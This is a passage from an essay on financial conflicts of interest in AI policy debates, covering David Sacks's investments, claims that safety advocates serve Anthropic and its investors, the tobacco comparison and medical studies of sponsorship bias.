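Casper and colleagues argue against delaying some AI regulation, for reasons that don't depend on who owns shares in AI companies. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. If scientists are unsure whether an ingredient is harmful, that can justify delaying a ban but not a label, which costs little and helps people find out.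 They list fifteen AI measures that would work like the label, including registering advanced models with the government, independent risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. They think ignorance about AI's risks is a reason to pass these measures quickly.

This is a good argument, but it applies less to the 2024 article than the critics suggest. Bommasani and colleagues kept their high standard for "highly committal" policy. They also wrote that transparency requirements would help people analyse risks, that a registry of capable models might be useful, and that someone should monitor the harm models do after release. These ideas include several of the critics' fifteen measures in some form.

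The two groups disagreed mostly about timing and detail. The 2024 authors wanted more study of which companies a transparency rule should cover and what those companies should have to report. They proposed four milestones, such as a classification of risks and a blueprint matching policies to circumstances. The critics found these "unworkably vague" and thought existing work arguably met them already. A vague commitment to transparency requires nothing of a company, so if the ties did any damage, they most likely did it by making the proposals vague.

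There is no direct evidence that company ties weakened the paper. Eight of its seventeen authors had no company tie in either list, and they signed the same text. One of them, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, had co-written a book arguing that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so he already had his own reason to be cautious about such estimates. But co-authors negotiate wording, and outsiders can't know who asked for which sentence.

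The critics also show only that regulation "might" affect the five authors' companies, which is weaker than showing that delay would help those companies. They don't work out how SB 1047 would have affected any of the six companies, so readers can't tell which of the five authors had a financial reason to want the bill to fail.

*Pitfalls* prints three quotations and invites readers to guess their sources, to show how familiar the language of delay is. They come from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a scientist who opposed action on climate change in 1990, and members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but people who are right to wait would use the same words, so the resemblance can't show that the members of Congress were wrong. Whether waiting was right depends on how strong the evidence was in each case, and by 1965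 the evidence against cigarettes was very strong.

### The comparison with tobacco

*Pitfalls* takes much of its tobacco comparison from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021). The latter title alludes to Project Whitecoat, replacing the white coat with the grey hoodie a computer scientist might wear. In Project Whitecoat, the cigarette company Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no previous links to tobacco who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke.

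In 1954, with cigarette sales falling after reports that smoking caused cancer, the tobacco companies took out a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to cooperate with those who protected public health, and set up a body to fund independent research. By 1986 that body was publicizing more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the science was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers often chose the projects. They turned down proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive and funded others that might shift the blame for lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping birds as pets.

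A company can influence a field without paying anyone to lie, by funding honest people to study something else. Abdalla and Abdalla suspected that technology companies were influencing research on AI ethics in a similar way, and they tried to measure how many academics had taken the companies' money.

They listed the tenure-track research professors in computer science at four universities (Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley) and searched their CVs and websites for links to fourteen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose research funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from one of the companies. When they also counted company-funded doctorates and past jobs, including internships, 125 of 148 (84%) had a tie. Among professors who had published on AI ethics between January 2015 and April 2020, 32 of 33 had a tie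 under this wider definition.

These percentages leave out everyone whose ties the researchers couldn't establish. On the wider definition, that was 119 of the 267 professors. The true share could be anywhere from 47% (125 ÷ 267), if none of the 119 had a tie, to 91% (244 ÷ 267), if all of them did. For the ethics group, which had 16 unknowns, the range is 65% to 98%.

The true figures are probably below 84% and 97%, because professors with ties were easier to classify. A single grant mentioned on a web page was enough to count a professor as tied, but the researchers needed something like a full CV to count one as untied. Still, at least 32 of the 49 professors working on AI ethics at these universities had at some time taken money from a company whose products they might have to judge.

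Abdalla and Abdalla counted ties but did not compare the views of tied and untied professors on regulation, so their numbers are not evidence that the ties favour light rules. Researchers in medicine and other fields have made such comparisons. Abdalla and Abdalla did not think a doctoral grant would consciously bias someone ten years later, but they expected people who spend a long time around a company to come to see ethical problems the way it does, as technical faults with technical fixes.

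Mohamed Abdalla had ties to technology companies by his own wider definition, but he still wrote one of the best-known attacks on their influence. He declared in that paper that he had been an intern at Google and had received funding from an institute that got about a third of its money from industry.

The comparison with tobacco is strongest on how money influences research. Both industries increased their funding of academics when public opinion turned against them and legislation looked more likely. Both could then cite the research as proof of good character. Leaked documents showed Google telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in work on some topics. Google has also accepted, when it suited the company, that funders can influence the work they pay for. It dismissed a watchdog's criticisms because the watchdog was funded by Oracle, a software company with an interest in hurting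 Google.

The comparison with tobacco is weaker on intent. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced them to release internal files, which showed that they privately accepted the link with cancer while paying to spread doubt about it. Nobody has found similar evidence for AI, and Abdalla and Abdalla wrote that they could not prove technology companies were trying to influence academics. They also acknowledged that most people think the technology industry has done more good than harm, and that critics often need the companies' permission to study their systems, which was never true of cigarettes.

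Another difference has grown since 2021. Tobacco executives denied that their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of several AI companies have said publicly that theirs could be catastrophic. There is genuine doubt about how likely this is, including among researchers with no company money. Academics who asked for more evidence about AI catastrophes in 2024 were right that the field lacked it, even if that wasn't a good reason to wait, while an academic who asked for more evidence about smoking in 1965 was ignoring a large body of work.

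### David Sacks's investments

Critics have made the same argument about David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Donald Trump chose in December 2024 as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks had founded the investment firm Craft Ventures and remained a partner there. He served as a special government employee, a temporary official who may work up to 130 days a year and keep an outside job. Within days of the announcement, *Trump's Selection of an "AI Czar" Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) warned that private interests could benefit from his authority.

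By March 2025 he and Craft had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency and related investments, at least $85 million of it his own, according to a government memo reported by Fortune (2025). A second memo in June covered AI, and Axios (2025) reported that he was selling his holdings in the big AI developers and cloud companies, including Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

Sacks kept many more investments than he sold. Public documents showed that he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). To work on policies that could affect companies he still had money in, he needed waivers, which are official permissions to act despite a financial interest. The cryptocurrency waiver, signed by the White House counsel on 5 March 2025 and quoted by The Lever,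 covered any conflict in "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". This meant he could work on rules for the whole industry, rather than, for example, a contract or lawsuit involving one named company.

That limit would stop officials from steering contracts to their own firms. It does little to keep company ties from weakening calls for regulation, because a decision to regulate AI lightly applies to the whole industry. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called his documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis, and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance.

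In late 2025 five New York Times reporters published an investigation of David Sacks's holdings. They counted 708 technology investments and 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI, figures that Gizmodo repeated. They also counted 438 companies labelled as software or hardware businesses that, in Gizmodo's words, "just happen to love AI". The reporters concluded that Sacks had positioned himself to benefit personally from his role. In *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, the campaign group Public Citizen called on him to resign and objected that his temporary status exempted him from important disclosure requirements.

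The count of 449 stakes doesn't show how large they are or how closely each company is tied to AI. By 2025, almost any software company could claim some tie. A single large holding in one AI developer could matter more than 400 small ones in companies that use AI to sort invoices. Better disclosure would have shown how significant the stakes were.

Sacks denied having a conflict. He said on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in promising investments "at a substantial cost to my net worth". He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers, and he accused the Times of ignoring facts that didn't fit its story. The Times stood by its reporting.

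His point about the cost is fair, and few of the analysts discussed so far have sold nearly as much. But what he gave up by selling some investments doesn't show how his policies affected the ones he kept. An official can lose money on his job overall and still have a financial reason to prefer one rule to another.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that Sacks had helped shape, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered onerous. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for such a measure. The order probably helped some of Craft's companies too, since small companies find it harder than Google does to follow fifty sets of rules. Sacks argued for a single national framework, and many people with no investments would agree with him.

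### Why an official's case is different

Sacks's conflict is more serious than a researcher's because he was a government official. Legislators can ignore an article by seventeen professors if they distrust it, but a state has to defend its law in court if the Justice Department challenges it. For that reason, a federal criminal law restricts what officials with financial interests may work on. Sacks needed formal waivers, while a think-tank analyst would have needed only an employer willing to accept the conflict.

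Sacks's case is weaker evidence for the critics' main claim. They worry about experts who appear neutral while making it respectable to delay regulation, and nobody mistook Sacks for a neutral expert. Trump chose a well-known investor who already favoured light regulation, and would presumably have found another if Sacks had declined. Sacks's investments and opinions may both come from his career backing technology companies. If so, selling every share would have changed his policies very little. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who wanted AI companies to stop pursuing superintelligence, took roughly this view, telling NPR that the conflicts troubled him less than Sacks's judgement.

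The time limit did more than the waivers to end the arrangement, though slowly. In September 2025 Senator Warren's office (2025) suspected that Sacks had exceeded the limit and asked him how many days he had worked. According to AllMind's *David Sacks says his time as Trump's crypto and AI czar has ended*, he left the post in 2026 after using up his 130 days and became co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology. In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

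Sacks's firm, Craft, also has ties to Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns to remove "red tape" from AI. That November, *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reported that a company filing in Utah listed three directors for the group, including Craft's president and its chief operating officer. Readers of the group's material should know this for the same reason that readers of the 2024 article should have known about World Labs and Databricks. Sacks would have little ground to object to that principle, since he has accused Anthropic of promoting fear of AI to get rules that suit its business.

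## Critics who say safety analysts serve Anthropic and its investors

Other critics think company ties are producing too much AI regulation. They argue that strict rules can protect a leading company from its rivals, and that many people who want such rules have ties to one leading company, Anthropic. Some used to work there. Others work for nonprofits whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic, or that hope for donations from its staff.

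The strongest version of the argument allows that analysts may be sincere. An analyst might truly fear that AI will escape human control, take her salary from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares, and recommend a licensing law that happens to raise the shares' price. She may never notice that her recommendation benefits her funder, but the foundation has less reason to look for mistakes in her work than if her recommendations cost it money.

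### How strict rules could help Anthropic

If a testing law cost every developer $20 million a year (another invented figure), a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance. A startup with revenue of $40 million would spend half, and might have to close or sell itself to a larger company. So a big developer could have selfish reasons to support a law that costs it money. When companies shape rules to serve themselves instead of the public, this is called regulatory capture.

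Cheap Chinese models are probably a bigger threat to Anthropic than small American startups. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reported in July 2026 that some Chinese models cost as little as 18 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that AI companies bill for), while comparable American models cost about $4. One American startup, Lindy, had moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to China's DeepSeek. Restrictions on Chinese models might bring such customers back. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, said the push for restrictions mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic, a "duopoly" that wanted to eliminate open-source competition. Doescher's *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (2026) argued that Anthropic can't withstand a more competitive industry unless its revenue keeps accelerating.

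Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety rules, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a political committee that favours AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). A company would be unlikely to fund support for rules it expected to ruin it, though it might accept a moderate cost for the sake of safety.

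### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's answer

In October 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay that described AI as a "real and mysterious creature" and urged companies to be open about what they were building. Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Digital Journal reported a further accusation, that Anthropic kept Democratic-aligned staff to lobby for "the old Biden AI agenda".

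Amodei replied the following week. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* described much of his statement as a list of ways Anthropic had cooperated with the Trump administration. The more substantial part was about SB 53, a California law that requires AI companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their safety protocols. Amodei said Anthropic supported the bill only after it exempted all but the largest developers.

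That answers the accusation about startups well. Under a law with that threshold, the startup with $40 million in revenue would pay nothing, and a company trying to stifle small competitors would not ask for such an exemption. The answer is weaker on motives in general, because SB 53, like the scaling policies Holden Karnofsky promoted, required companies to do something Anthropic already did.

404 Media thought many of the industry's critics would agree with Sacks that the warnings were self-serving, but that his own investments made the argument less compelling coming from him.

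But Sacks was accusing a company, and people expect companies to lobby for themselves. Critics who want to show that supposedly independent analysts serve Anthropic have to connect those analysts to the company, and most have done so by tracing one donor's money.

### Dustin Moskovitz's shares

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives away. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

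Moskovitz also had a role at the company. In October 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, he said that he chaired Open Philanthropy and was a board observer at Anthropic, meaning that he could attend board meetings but not vote. Critics can therefore cite his own account of a close tie between Anthropic and one of the largest funders of AI safety research.

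In 2025 he moved his Anthropic stake to what the Washington Examiner called "his charity" to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The newspaper said the stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million. The New York Times expected it to be worth "billions" when Anthropic listed in November 2026, according to a passage quoted by Matrice Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

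Both are press estimates, not share counts from a filing, but they can be compared with Anthropic's valuations. Investors valued the company at $60 billion in January 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026, so the transfer presumably took place at a valuation between the two. By late November 2026 the whole company was worth roughly $1 trillion. If the charity has sold nothing, a $500 million stake would have grown to somewhere between

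$500 million × (1,000 ÷ 380) ≈ $1.3 billion

and

$500 million × (1,000 ÷ 60) ≈ $8.3 billion,

less the effect of newly issued shares. "Billions" is therefore plausible, but a more exact figure would need a record of what the charity holds.

The transfer means that Moskovitz should no longer profit personally if the shares rise, but his charity will have more to give away. That charity is presumably Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, though it could be another body. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* explains that Good Ventures has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient Giving. If Good Ventures holds the shares, think tanks that depend on Coefficient Giving have an indirect interest in Anthropic's success.

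The Times reported that Moskovitz was worried that Anthropic, and AI in general, were advancing too quickly for society to control. He said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety". The article described his role as a board observer in the past tense.

### From Open Philanthropy's grants to the White House

Between 2019 and 2021, Open Philanthropy gave $97 million to CSET, the Georgetown think tank where Helen Toner worked. This was nearly all of the centre's funding. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he hired Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's research on AI and cybersecurity, and asked him to help develop the administration's AI policies. Matheny went on to run RAND and was briefly one of Anthropic's trustees.

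Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that the White House borrowed Buchanan under a law that lets agencies take staff from universities. Georgetown continued to pay his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers, not Moskovitz, paid for his work in government.

Buchanan helped design limits on exporting the most advanced AI chips to China. In 2025 Anthropic urged the new Trump administration to keep the controls. Both facts are on record, and the controls probably do help Anthropic, since Chinese developers with fewer chips should find it harder to compete. Critics infer the motives, suggesting that Buchanan favoured the controls because of who had funded his research centre, or that the funder supported people like him to protect an investment.

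The dates weaken much of this criticism. Open Philanthropy began funding CSET two years before Anthropic existed, so it can't have made those first grants to help the company. When Buchanan joined the White House, Anthropic was new and had not yet released a chatbot. Its letter asking Trump to keep the controls came after Biden had left office. But Moskovitz personally owned the shares throughout Matheny's time in the White House and didn't transfer them until 2025.

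The critics' best evidence is a remark Moskovitz made to Stratechery while defending Open Philanthropy's record: "We certainly were involved in the chip exports." He did not explain how, but the remark makes it hard to argue that his money had no influence on the policy. His stated reason was that he thinks very powerful AI may arrive soon. Someone who believed that would want to keep advanced chips from China even if he owned no shares.

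He also said he had sometimes disagreed with Open Philanthropy's programme officers but hadn't had time to pursue the argument. This suggests that the staff were not simply carrying out an investor's wishes. That may be less true in future, because he said one reason for stepping down as chief executive of his software company, Asana, was to concentrate on such questions.

### Cruz's letters and the Washington Examiner's investigations

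In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to several federal agencies about AI experts on loan from outside institutions. He said there was reason for concern that these experts were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people", and he named Moskovitz. He also claimed that large AI companies were in effect influencing Biden's policy from the inside to advance an "anti-competitive agenda".

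Cruz's concern about funders was fair. An official who expects to return to a research centre has a reason to stay on good terms with the donor who pays for it. Cruz's claim about companies needs more evidence, because Open Philanthropy is not an AI company. He would have to show that Anthropic or another developer asked for something and that a borrowed expert delivered it. The documents the Washington Examiner published in April 2026 show who hired Buchanan and who paid him, but they contain no evidence of such an exchange.

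Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He said he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, and pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. His reply addresses misconduct, but a careful critic would argue that someone can follow every rule and still have come to Washington because a wealthy donor liked his ideas.

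The newspaper qualified its own story in a similar way, noting that Buchanan's and Matheny's ties to CSET didn't mean the centre or its donors dictated their opinions, because donors often support people who already agree with them. But a donor can still make those people's views more prominent by paying for their reports, staff and trips to Washington.

In September the same newspaper published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), which alleged that Anthropic's allies back several of the organisations warning the public about AI. "Allies" is a loose word here, because it could cover both donors who hold Anthropic shares, and so have a financial interest in its success, and donors with no such interest who merely think it is the most responsible developer. A week later Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Trump's allies were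 trying to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". Some of the people repeating the accusation clearly had political reasons to do so, which is a reason to discount their claims, just as owning shares would be.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI models. Burns was a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and, most recently, Anthropic. After four days the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow.

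The official explanation was vaguer. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department chose someone else. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve, and a spokesman praised the scientific leadership of his replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Neither mentioned a conflict of interest in the published remarks.

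Burns did have a conflict of interest, and it would soon have mattered. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign users from Anthropic's two strongest models because of the models' hacking abilities, then lifted the restrictions about two weeks later. According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, Anthropic said the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If Burns had been in charge, that verdict would have come from an office run by someone who had left Anthropic only months earlier, and Anthropic's rivals would have had good reason to complain.

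Still, a conflict of interest does not explain the decision very well. Burns had reportedly sold his Anthropic shares, and he could have recused himself from decisions about the company, though that would have kept him out of a large part of the director's job. Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, works at the same centre. The department must also have known about Burns's past employment when it chose him.

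The administration's dispute with Anthropic is a more likely explanation. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. If that was the reason, selling his shares would not have saved Burns's job, because the objection was to Anthropic itself. Fall, who replaced him, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of the centre's parent agency took over as acting director.

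### Jacob Coxon's shares in two companies

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". The Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) noted that sceptics think AI companies talk about danger to make their products seem all-powerful.

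Coxon's finances became part of the argument within a day. He said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. But he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

Conservative writers remained suspicious. The Daily Wire argued that a few people gain from AI hysteria and everyone else loses. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested the resignation had been "orchestrated".

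Orchestrating Coxon's resignation would have been a strange way to help Anthropic. He accused the company of racing recklessly towards AI that improves itself, two months before it listed its shares. On the day trading began, he spoke outside its headquarters to more than a hundred protesters who wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. He did tell Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. A secret ally might say that, but an honest critic might also say it if it were true.

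His OpenAI shares deserve more attention than the theory about Anthropic. If his warning had harmed only Anthropic, some of its customers might have moved to OpenAI, and he could have gained. But he attacked both companies by name and called for an international slowdown, which would probably reduce the value of both. A reader who believed that these companies would soon own "superhuman systems" might want to buy shares in them, but that seems an indirect way for him to make money. He could remove the doubt by selling his shares. OpenAI had bought shares from current and former staff in August, so he may already have had a chance to sell.

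Giving up unvested equity is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong about AI. He didn't say how much the equity was worth, so outsiders can't tell how much he gave up.

### Which rules would cost Anthropic money

The policies that safety analysts recommend would affect Anthropic in different ways. Chip controls and restrictions on Chinese models would probably help it. SB 53 made little difference to its costs. A ban on AI systems that build their successors would seriously harm it, because investors are paying for its future models. An analyst who campaigns for that ban is working against the interests of Anthropic's shareholders, whoever pays her salary.

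Governments that take the dangers seriously can also act against Anthropic first. The June order applied to Anthropic's models, and the company's warnings about what such models could do had helped create the concern behind it.

It is harder to say whether a slowdown that applies to every company would serve Anthropic's interests. In July 2026 Anthropic joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as arguably in the strongest position of any AI developer at the time. If every company had to slow down equally, the leader would lose some growth but might keep its lead for longer. Critics can reasonably point out that this would hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone.

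Many safety advocates are openly hostile to Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic's spokesperson replied that it had tried to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that developers would compete on safety. Adler's comment refutes the claim that the whole safety movement works for Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence about organisations that depend on money from Anthropic's investors or staff.

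Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks those organisations are too gentle. She has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Moskovitz's own views could be a simpler explanation. He told Stratechery that the people who want a pause are a particular subgroup and that he had not signed their letter.

Elmore thinks the money makes safety groups too lenient, while Sacks and Cruz think it makes policy too strict. Both complaints could be right. A shareholder who cared only about profit would want rules tough enough to hold back Anthropic's rivals but mild enough to let Anthropic carry on. But someone with no financial stake and moderate views about the danger of AI might want much the same rules, so an outsider can't tell an analyst's motive from the recommendation.

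### Safety advocates' worries about Anthropic's donations

Some people in the safety movement worry most about donations that Anthropic's founders and employees have yet to make. The company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Thousands of other employees may give too. Much of the money will probably go to global health and other causes unrelated to AI, but even a small share would be a very large sum for the nonprofits that study AI companies.

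Critics sometimes treat all of this money as funding for AI campaigning. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, reported that a network centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and had another $37.8 billion in public pledges. The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the New York Post's coverage of those figures deceptive. The $37.8 billion equals Transformer's calculation of the pledges by Anthropic's co-founders when the company was worth $380 billion, and those pledges are to charity in general. The Bull Moose Project itself attributed $611 million of the $5.9 billion, about a tenth, to political candidates, advocacy groups and AI safety organisations.

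The worry about softened criticism holds even if the donation totals are inflated. Transformer quoted a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with safety researchers, who predicted that donors from AI companies would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". The commenter also warned that critics could portray groups that took the money as a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing.

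Those nonprofits' rules on donations differ widely. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that in practice it is generally stricter and has turned down donations. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large developers. The Center for AI Safety and two other research groups, FAR AI and MIRI, had no published policy on donations from those developers' employees.

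Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, yet it published Elmore's accusation against that funder and asked whether money from Anthropic's staff would weaken scrutiny of the company. Its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, does not currently accept personal donations from employees of the leading developers. So a group can take money from this network and still criticise it, at least while the publisher has its own rules on donations and the largest sums are still to come.

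Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said his organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He didn't think it had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. But Smith called Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expected it to be one of two main channels for the new donations. Berger would therefore have more to distribute if Anthropic's shares rose, even if he feels no loyalty to the company.

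Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, but nonprofits are already planning for the money. A director who hopes to double her staff with it next year has a reason to be careful about what she publishes now. A disclosure rule that covers only donations already received would not reveal this conflict of interest.

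## Do company ties change what experts conclude?

All four positions depend on a guess about how much company ties affect experts' conclusions. Supporters of divestment and both groups of critics assume the effect is large, while supporters of disclosure assume it is small, or at least easy for readers to correct for. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have compared thousands of trials by who funded them and who ran them.

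### Drug trials and their sponsors

Bias is easier to look for in drug trials than in policy papers. Most trials test whether a treatment works, and most trial reports name the sponsor, so a researcher can count the successes. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) covers 75 papers that had done this for drugs and medical devices. Together those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

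Company-sponsored studies had favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. So if 50 of every 100 independent studies endorsed a product, about 67 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The difference in conclusions is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) ran from 1.19 to 1.51. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

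Weaker methods did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies were about as good as the others at randomising patients and reporting all their outcomes, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received the treatment. The bias must therefore come from something the standard checks don't cover. For instance, a company might test its drug against a weak competitor, which would make the drug look better than it is even if the trial were perfectly run.

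Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies. This is worrying for policy research, which often has no table of results to check a conclusion against.

### Investigators' own money

Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, tried to separate researchers' personal ties, such as shares and consulting fees, from company sponsorship of the study. They searched a random sample of 195 drug trials published in 2013 for payments from the drug's maker to each trial's first and last authors. Of these 397 investigators, 231 had a tie, most often a consulting fee. Thirty-four of the 231 had not declared it in the paper, although the journal had given them the chance.

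The drug succeeded in 103 of the 132 trials that had an investigator with company ties (78%) and in 33 of the 63 that did not (52%). The odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 3.2 times as high in the trials with ties. After adjusting for whether a company had funded the trial, Ahn and colleagues put the figure at 3.6, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 7.7. The figure barely changed when they also adjusted for sample size, medical specialty, the author's country, the type of comparison and several other features.

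The adjustment for funding matters because earlier studies of investigators' ties had disagreed. One reason, Lundh and Bero pointed out in *The ties that bind* (2017), is that investigators with ties tend to run trials that companies also fund. However, Ahn and colleagues had too little data on trials without company funding to learn much from them. Their estimate for those trials was 2.5, with an interval from 0.42 to 15.

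They said their study could not establish cause. Companies may be slow to publish failed trials, and they also seek out experienced researchers. A researcher with several offers may well choose the most promising drug, in which case her expertise would explain both the tie and the good result.

Evidence from medical trials suggests that the type of company tie matters. *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) examined 509 trials in three leading medical journals. When at least one author owned stock in the company funding the trial, the treatment succeeded in 61 of 81 trials (75%), compared with 172 of the other 428 (40%). After adjustment for funding and other ties, stock ownership was still associated with about 3.5 times the odds of success, but having a company employee among the authors no longer made a clear difference.

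This result seems to strongly support divestment, but the evidence has limits. Companies fully funded 74 of the 81 trials with a shareholding author, and many of those trials also had company employees as authors. This overlap makes it hard to separate the effect of shareholding from the effects of funding and employment, and Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado themselves urged caution about the adjusted figures.

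*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 company-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 91.5% of trials with an industry author and 78.8% of those without. This suggests that company jobs may matter, though some of the industry authors presumably owned shares too. However, *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of 178 hand surgery trials, reports no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder.

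### From trials to advice

Medical guidelines, advisory committee reports and opinion pieces are more like a paper on AI licensing than a randomised trial is, because their authors weigh evidence and recommend something. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues reviewed studies of such documents and of narrative reviews, in which an expert surveys a field without a fixed method. NHS's *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* puts the number of studies at 21.

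Nejstgaard and colleagues found that authors with financial conflicts recommended the drug or device 1.26 times as often as authors without them, with a confidence interval of 1.09 to 1.44. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* gives the same estimate for guidelines alone, but with an interval of 0.93 to 1.69, so the true effect for guidelines could be zero. The reviewers also warned that other differences between the two groups might account for some of the gap.

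The corresponding ratio in Ahn and colleagues' sample of trials was 78 ÷ 52, or 1.5. The samples are too different for a proper comparison, but these figures don't show that ties matter more in advice than in trials, even though advisers have more discretion. The medical evidence therefore doesn't support assuming that shares must corrupt a policy paper more than a drug trial.

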